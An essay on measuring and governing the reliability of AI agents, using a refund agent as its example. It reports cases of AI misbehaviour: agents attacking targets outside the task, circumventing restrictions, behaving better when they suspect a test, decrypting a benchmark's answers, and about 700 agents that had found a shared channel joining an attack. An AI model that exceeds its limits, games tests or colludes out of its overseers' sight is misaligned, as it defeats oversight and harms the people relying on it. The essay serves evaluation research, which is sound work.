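Tests of real agents show that a small change in the situation can greatly change their behaviour. OpenAI gave Astra very hard cybersecurity tasks and planted off-limits targets nearby. Astra never attacked them, though OpenAI warns that this doesn't show it would respect every limit elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a different simulation of difficult cybersecurity tasks, in which Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's result would not have predicted the 12% rate.

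### More authority as a change to the agent

Raising the payment limit changes the agent's configuration, even though the model and instructions stay the same. The manager can reasonably argue that the change is small, and she can test this by replaying old requests under the new limit.

A change in how people around the agent behave is easier to overlook. If employees used to question odd-looking refunds but stop because the agent's record is so good, that record comes from a safer arrangement than the one now in use.

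### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers often measure it by counting how many samples of the model's written reasoning mention that the task might be a test.

Apollo Research and OpenAI published measurements of this kind in September 2025. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes a training run in which the rate rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one. The researchers also edited models' reasoning to see whether awareness affected behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about testing and decreased when they inserted such remarks.

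This is evidence that the models behaved better partly because they suspected a test, so their scores made them look safer than they were. It doesn't show how often they would misbehave in ordinary use. Hobbhahn acknowledges that deleting the remarks may not remove the suspicion, so the experiment could understate the effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, whose researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals to suppress its remarks about testing. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave.

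The rates at which models mention evaluation have since risen. In Apollo's tests at the second-highest level of reasoning effort, 41.1% of Astra's samples mentioned evaluation, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the highest level, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence that Astra behaves well or badly.

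Replaying real work produces fewer such remarks. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue each one with simulated tools. Astra mentioned evaluation in 9.6% of its replays and Sol in 2.8%. The rate in the original work, which came from several models, was 0.76%. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's.

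Stated awareness can't explain much of that difference. Among tasks where neither model mentioned evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Astra mentioned evaluation in 9.6% of tasks. Even if awareness had prevented every serious failure in those tasks, and they were otherwise typical, Astra's rate without it would be 0.070% instead of 0.063%. Under the same assumptions, the rate of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests at the highest effort would double. Neither calculation covers unstated awareness.

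Other researchers have found little effect on conduct. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that inserting or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between contexts. These results don't necessarily contradict Apollo's, because they concern different models and mostly different behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so frequent recognition of tests doesn't by itself prove that a model behaves well only because it is being tested.

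Counting a model's remarks about being tested is also a poor way to measure its awareness of testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open-weight models wrote with their internal signals. At the best point in each model, the signals distinguished prompts in real conversations from those in an honesty test, although the two sets may also differ in style. But the signals hardly predicted which replies would mention testing, with correlations no higher than 0.19.

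The count also depends heavily on how the grader scores the replies. A language model judged replies from the trained versions of two models on a scale from 0 to 3, and found some sign of awareness in about 3% to 6% of them. When it judged the same replies on a scale from 0 to 100, the figure was 57% to 67%. Rates from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare.

A model can also recognise a test and change its behaviour without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After they removed every detected remark about testing, the difference in style remained, at 7 points in one model and 65 in another. Because they had trained the models to do this, the result shows only that a model that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of it.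 Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 also didn't always say when it was aware of being evaluated.

Believing it is being tested can make an agent behave worse as well as better. Heidari and colleagues cite an experiment on 1,266 web-research questions in which Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find an answer honestly, twice worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. The UK AI Security Institute notes that in past security incidents, some models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then exceeded their limits. An agent that mistook a real $50,000 claim for a test might be careless with the money.

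For small refunds, the manager has a strong reply. The shop randomly selects episodes for grading after the agent has finished them, so nothing in a request can reveal whether its episode will be graded. If the agent behaves well because it suspects grading, it has the same reason to do so in all 2,000 episodes each week.

That reply doesn't cover large claims, because the record contains none. To learn in advance how the agent would handle them, the shop would have to replay or invent some, and the agent might recognise that a $50,000 claim was invented. Replays based on real trade claims that employees handled would be more convincing. When OpenAI asked a language model to tell Astra's replays from the original work, the model mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

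### Copies that fail together

Companies often run many copies of one agent at once, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that the copies' failures can be far from independent. If they were independent, a few copies might fail on a bad day while the rest carried on.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, using several models, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score their work.

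The 58% covers only the 1,200 agents that had found the shared channel. The 700 that joined the attack were at most about 3.5% of all those launched, so the figures don't mean that 58% of copies of a model will join an attack. The figures also don't isolate the effect of sharing a model, because the agents influenced one another and many had received impossible tasks by mistake. But all three causes could make failures cluster in other deployments.

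It would help if the manager's copies had no means of communicating, but a trick that fools one copy is still likely to fool the others. Newer models may also be less likely to cooperate in this way. In OpenAI's test with a simulated message board, Sol followed improper instructions from other agents in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had noticed communication between agents working for the same user in internal testing, but says its measurements don't cover it.

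Failures that share a cause also make a clean record less informative. Suppose the shop has handled 1,000 large claims, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe failure. The failures could be independent, or each fraudster who finds a weakness could use it on ten claims before anyone notices.

| | Independent failures | Failures in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected severe failures | 1 | 1 |
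| Chance of a clean record | 37% | 90% |
| Largest loss from one cause | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 95% upper limit after a clean record | 0.3% | 3% |

The average risk is the same whether failures are grouped or independent, but grouped failures are much more likely to leave the record clean and do ten times as much damage when they happen. If failures are grouped, the 1,000 clean claims provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones.

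### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Even if all five premises hold, the manager has shown only that the next claim will probably go well. In *Low stakes alignment*, an essay on training AI systems to act as people intend, the AI researcher Paul Christiano explains when that is enough. He calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

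His formal version uses three quantities. ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the system makes before its owner can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that acts as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρk√T.

If the system makes four times as many decisions, the permitted total shortfall only doubles, so the average per decision halves. The limit is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano notes that the mathematics guarantees such a result only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, and gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

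In a low-stakes setting, the owner can tolerate future episodes that differ from past ones. If customers start making a new kind of request, the agent may handle it badly for a while, but the owner can retrain it on the new cases before the losses become serious. In a high-stakes setting, the agent has to handle new kinds of request correctly the first time, so the owner needs the record to predict its behaviour.

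The shop can estimate its own ρk. Suppose it grades one episode in 20, and an alarm goes off after ten graded failures in a row, as with the CUSUM described earlier. If every small refund suddenly went wrong, about 200 would go out before the alarm, at a cost of at most $100,000 and probably much less. If the shop kept a separate chart for large claims and graded them at the same rate, about 200 of those would also go out before the alarm, and they could cost $10 million. At 10 claims a week, the alarm would take 20 weeks.

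A setting is high-stakes if an agent can do great, irreversible harm in a few actions, for example by deleting a company's only copy of its data. Irreversible actions alone don't make a setting high-stakes, because some, like sending one curt email, do little harm. Running many copies of an agent can also raise the stakes, because together they make more decisions before anyone can respond.

An agent may be tested in a different kind of setting from the one its owner cares about. In a test that OpenAI describes as mainly low-stakes, Astra tried to get around a restriction in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. An agent might be more careful when more money is involved, but a low-stakes test can't show whether it would be.

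The shop can make large claims low-stakes again by having an employee approve each one before it is paid. A wrong decision by the agent then wastes a few minutes of the employee's time, provided she catches it, so the agent's average success rate is again a sensible basis for deciding whether to use it.

Christiano warns that low-stakes decisions can still add up to great harm if people can't understand what the system is doing. If the refund agent overpaid every customer by $2, and the grading rule allowed differences that small, every refund could pass. The shop would have lost $48,000 after 24,000 episodes.

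## Putting the measures together in one assessment

After 12 weeks, the shop has several measures of its agent and must decide whether to leave it in charge of refunds, restrict it or give it more authority. The shop can combine the measures into a composite score, usually a weighted average, or set a separate minimum for each. High consistency can make up for a low success rate in a composite, but not when each measure has its own minimum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that decision theorists call the composite approach compensatory and the separate minimums non-compensatory.

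### The overall score of Rabanser and colleagues

Rabanser and colleagues use both approaches. Their overall reliability score is

R = (consistency + predictability + robustness)/3.

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Consistency averages how closely repeated runs agree in their outcomes, actions and use of resources such as time and money. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result. An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 on a task if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. Robustness compares the agent's accuracy under faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions with its normal accuracy.

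The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the violations. The team leaves it out of the overall score because severe violations are rare and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent behaves safely on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1%. Its safety score is 0.99. If its other three scores average 0.80, adding safety with equal weight would raise its overall score to about 0.85. The team therefore treats any decline in safety as a breach of a separate requirement. In their post about the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues said they also left safety out for a more practical reason, because they were still working out how to measure it.

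The equal weights are only a default, and the team advises users to look at the separate measures too. The overall score leaves out the success rate, which a shop would also need.

### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents, and scores them on success and outcome consistency.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 94% | 88% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.78 | 0.96 |
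| Composite with 80% of the weight on success | 0.908 | 0.896 |
| Composite with equal weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Agent A has the higher combined score only if success gets more than 75% of the weight. The data can't determine what the weight should be. A rise of one percentage point in success means 20 fewer failed requests a week, but a rise of 0.01 in consistency can't be converted into a practical result like that. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that putting two scores on the same scale doesn't make a given rise equally valuable on both. Equal weights don't solve this, because a measure that varies more between agents has more influence on the ranking.

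*StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run online shops, shows both effects in real scores. Its composite gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. With those weights, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol 0.552 to 0.538. When reliability's weight rose to 40% and that of business results fell to 50%, Sol won 0.619 to 0.608. The published figures also imply that all seven models scored about 1 on continuity, so its 10% weight had almost no effect on the ranking.

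However, the top four models and the last one kept their places. In *CogArena* (2026), which has agents take part in behavioural experiments, all four weightings gave the same order. Reversals mostly affect agents with close scores. Anyone who publishes a composite score should also publish its components so that readers can try other weights.

A composite score can't safely serve as a minimum requirement, whatever its weights. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof. If the critical measure has weight w, an agent that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else has a composite of 1 − w, so it beats any agent that scores less than 1 − w on every measure. For example, if the critical measure is safety and w is 0.3, an agent that scores 0 on safety can still get 0.7 and beat an agent that scores 0.6 on every measure. The paper concludes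 that a composite may be used to rank systems that have already met the minimums, but not to establish that they meet them.

A compromise is to cap the composite. AgentPex, a tool described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), checks the record of an agent's work against its instructions and calculates

score = the lower of (lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores).

An episode that averages 0.85 but scores 0.2 on a critical check gets an overall score of 0.2. This works well for a single episode. But if the shop then averages the scores of 10,000 episodes, one catastrophe lowers the result by at most 0.0001, so averaging again hides the failure.

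Each separate minimum adds another chance of rejecting an acceptable agent. If such an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of five minimums, and the results are independent, it has only a 77% chance of meeting all five. The shop should therefore set minimums only for measures that would change its decision.

### Error budgets

Software companies often manage ordinary failures with a service-level objective, which is a target for the share of requests that succeed over a stated period. The error budget is 100% minus the target. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service with a target of 99.9% receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so its budget is 3,000 errors. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of that budget.

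For the refund agent, a target of 88% over four weeks would allow a budget of 960 failures in 8,000 episodes. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would fail about 800 times. While some of the budget remains, the engineers may try new models and instructions. Once they have used it up, they stop making changes and work on the failures. Google's *Embracing Risk* recommends this arrangement because both sides agree on the rule beforehand, so the decision doesn't depend on negotiating skill.

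The shop's version is less exact than Google's because Google's monitoring can count every failed request, while the shop grades 400 of its 8,000 episodes and has to estimate the rest. An agent with a 90% success rate would appear to exceed the budget in about 8% of four-week periods. One with an 86% success rate, which does exceed the budget, would appear to stay within it in about 14% of periods.

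A target below 100% makes sense when failures do little harm and someone can fix them. Google argues that each further improvement takes more resources and benefits users less, so its teams try to exceed their targets, but only slightly. They treat the failures a target still allows as room to take risks.

That reasoning doesn't apply to severe failures, because engineers shouldn't treat a misdirected refund as part of an allowance. Google makes a similar distinction for an app that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, the engineers should fix the fault quickly. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, they should take the whole service down while they investigate, even though the two faults might count equally in a simple tally of errors.

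Severe failures are also too rare to control with a budget. Suppose the shop allowed a severe failure in 1 in 10,000 episodes, or 0.8 in four weeks. At exactly that rate, the graded sample would contain no severe failures in 96% of four-week periods. At ten times that rate, it would still contain none in 67% of them. A better rule is to stop the affected kind of refund after any severe failure, however the shop learns of it, until someone has found the cause.

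### The refund agent's 12-week assessment

Here is how the shop might write up its record, with 95% intervals. It assumes that nobody changed the agent during the 12 weeks.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Release baseline 14, with the same instructions, tools and named model version throughout, and a $500 limit on each refund. The vendor may have updated the model without notice. |
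| Exposure | 24,000 episodes in 12 weeks, 80% simple and 20% complex. The agent passed 3% to employees. |
| Grading | An expert graded 100 random episodes a week after the agent had finished them. A pass means that the outcome followed the shop's policy, including correct refusals and handovers. |
| Success rate | 1,080 of 1,200, or 90% (88.2% to 91.6%). Simple requests 95% (93% to 96%), complex requests 70% (64% to 75%). |
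| Outcome consistency | 0.68 (0.57 to 0.77), from 200 random past requests replayed twice each in a test environment |
| Trend | 90.5% in weeks 1 to 6 and 89.5% in weeks 7 to 12, a change of −1 point (−4.4 to +2.4). The CUSUM gave no alarm. |
| Severe failures | None in 1,200 graded episodes. The upper limit is 0.25%, or 60 in 24,000 episodes. |
| Not observed | Refunds above $500, trade customers, furniture returns, the holiday season, and harm that came to light after grading |

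The shop reports an interval for the trend instead of writing "no significant change", because the agent could still have declined by more than four points. None of the intervals accounts for the possibility that the grader is lenient.

The last row is the easiest to leave out, because no grade prompts anyone to write it. It is also the row the manager will need most when she considers giving the agent larger claims.

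### Small refunds and large ones

A minimum success rate should depend on what a failure costs and what the alternative costs. Suppose a failure costs L, an employee would handle the same request for c, and employees make no mistakes. If p is the agent's success rate, its failures cost (1 − p)L per request on average. Using the agent is cheaper, apart from its own running costs, if this is less than c, so the minimum is

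p = 1 − c/L.

An ordinary failure on a small refund costs the shop $20. If an employee would cost $4 per request, the minimum success rate is 80%, and the agent's whole interval is above that.

The shop should check that severe failures wouldn't reverse this conclusion. At the pessimistic end of both intervals, 11.8% of episodes fail at a cost of $20 each, and 0.25% send up to $500 to the wrong person. Together these cost at most $3.61 per request, still less than $4. The record therefore supports continued use for small refunds, largely because the payment limit keeps the worst loss small. The calculation covers only financial losses.

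For trade claims of up to $50,000, the same formula gives a much higher minimum success rate. If an employee can settle a claim for $50 and a wrong decision can cost the full $50,000, the agent would need to be right 99.9% of the time. Even if its 70% success rate on complex requests carried over to these claims, it would get about 3 of the 10 each week wrong. Those errors could cost the shop up to $150,000 a week, while using the agent would save $500 in staff time.

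Rabanser and colleagues reach a similar figure by judgment. They think agents acting alone when the stakes are high need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. They also think an owner could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into regular use. They would set lower requirements for an agent whose work a person reviews.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary of its results, goes further and lists customer service among the uses for which 90% success with unpredictable failures is unacceptable. That standard seems too strict for small refunds if a failure costs only $20 and an employee can correct it. It would be right for a shop where each failure cost $100, because the minimum success rate would then be 96%.

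If an employee approves each trade payment, the shop can also grade every recommendation the agent makes. But showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would require 3,000 claims without a failure, which would take almost six years at 10 claims a week. The shop should expect to keep an employee approving the largest claims.

### Wrong promotion and wrong restriction

The shop can make two mistakes. It can give authority to an agent that falls short of the minimum, or withhold it from one that meets it. If the first mistake costs P and the second costs R, the shop should promote the agent only if the probability that it meets the minimum is greater than

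P/(P + R).

If wrongly trusting the agent and wrongly restricting it are equally harmful, the shop should trust it only when the probability that it meets the minimum success rate is above 50%. If wrongly trusting it is nine times as harmful, the probability must be above 90%. For furniture returns, the earlier estimate gave a 26% probability that the success rate was at least 85%. With that minimum, the shop should leave furniture returns to the agent only if wrongly restricting it would be at least about three times as harmful as wrongly trusting it.

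The shop can also discover a wrong promotion more easily than a wrong restriction. A wrongly promoted agent will produce failures, some of which will appear among the grades, while a wrongly restricted agent produces no new grades that could reveal the mistake. To check a restricted agent without risking any money, the shop can let it draft decisions that employees don't see until they have made their own, then compare the drafts with the employees' decisions.

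An agent close to the minimum may pass one review and fail the next by chance. To avoid repeatedly changing its authority, the shop can set a higher threshold for promoting an agent than for keeping it at its current level. For example, it might let an agent handle a new kind of refund at 88% and withdraw that permission only below 82%. This delays the response to a real decline, so the gap between the thresholds should be narrow where failures are expensive.

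### When the measure becomes the target

People who know how the shop will judge an agent can improve its score without improving its work. The refund agent's success rate counts correct handovers as successes. If its engineers told it to pass every complex request to an employee, and the shop accepted all those handovers as correct, its success rate would rise from 90% to 96%. Employees would have to handle at least 400 requests a week instead of 60. This policy may be sensible, but the higher success rate wouldn't show that the agent had improved, so the assessment also gives the share of requests handed over.

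A measure reported alone can also directly reward worse behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues include a harm severity score in their safety score, calculated as 1 minus the average severity of the tasks on which the agent broke a rule. They give a low-severity violation 0.25 and a high-severity one 1. An agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks has a harm severity score of 0. If it also commits low-severity violations on three other tasks, the average severity falls to 0.44 and the harm severity score rises to 0.56. The full safety score also counts how often violations occur, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.98.

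The team warns that optimising reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. They also worry that companies will treat a good score as sufficient for release, when it is only one of the conditions.

The shop can make this harder by having someone who doesn't report to the agent's engineers do the grading and check a random sample of handovers. Honest engineers may still concentrate on whatever the assessment measures, so the shop should occasionally read some episodes without a scoring sheet.

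### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they go on the market. The European Commission's *Article 72* gives the current text of the rule, which requires these providers to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The monitoring system must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, so that the provider can check whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan. Article 72 sets no minimum success rate, sample size or statistical method. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, which will be voluntary.

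The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, Article 72 has little practical effect, because it requires providers to monitor compliance with them.

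High-risk systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. For agents, the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

The listed areas include employment, education and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside these areas, but an agent that interviews job applicants is much more likely to be covered.
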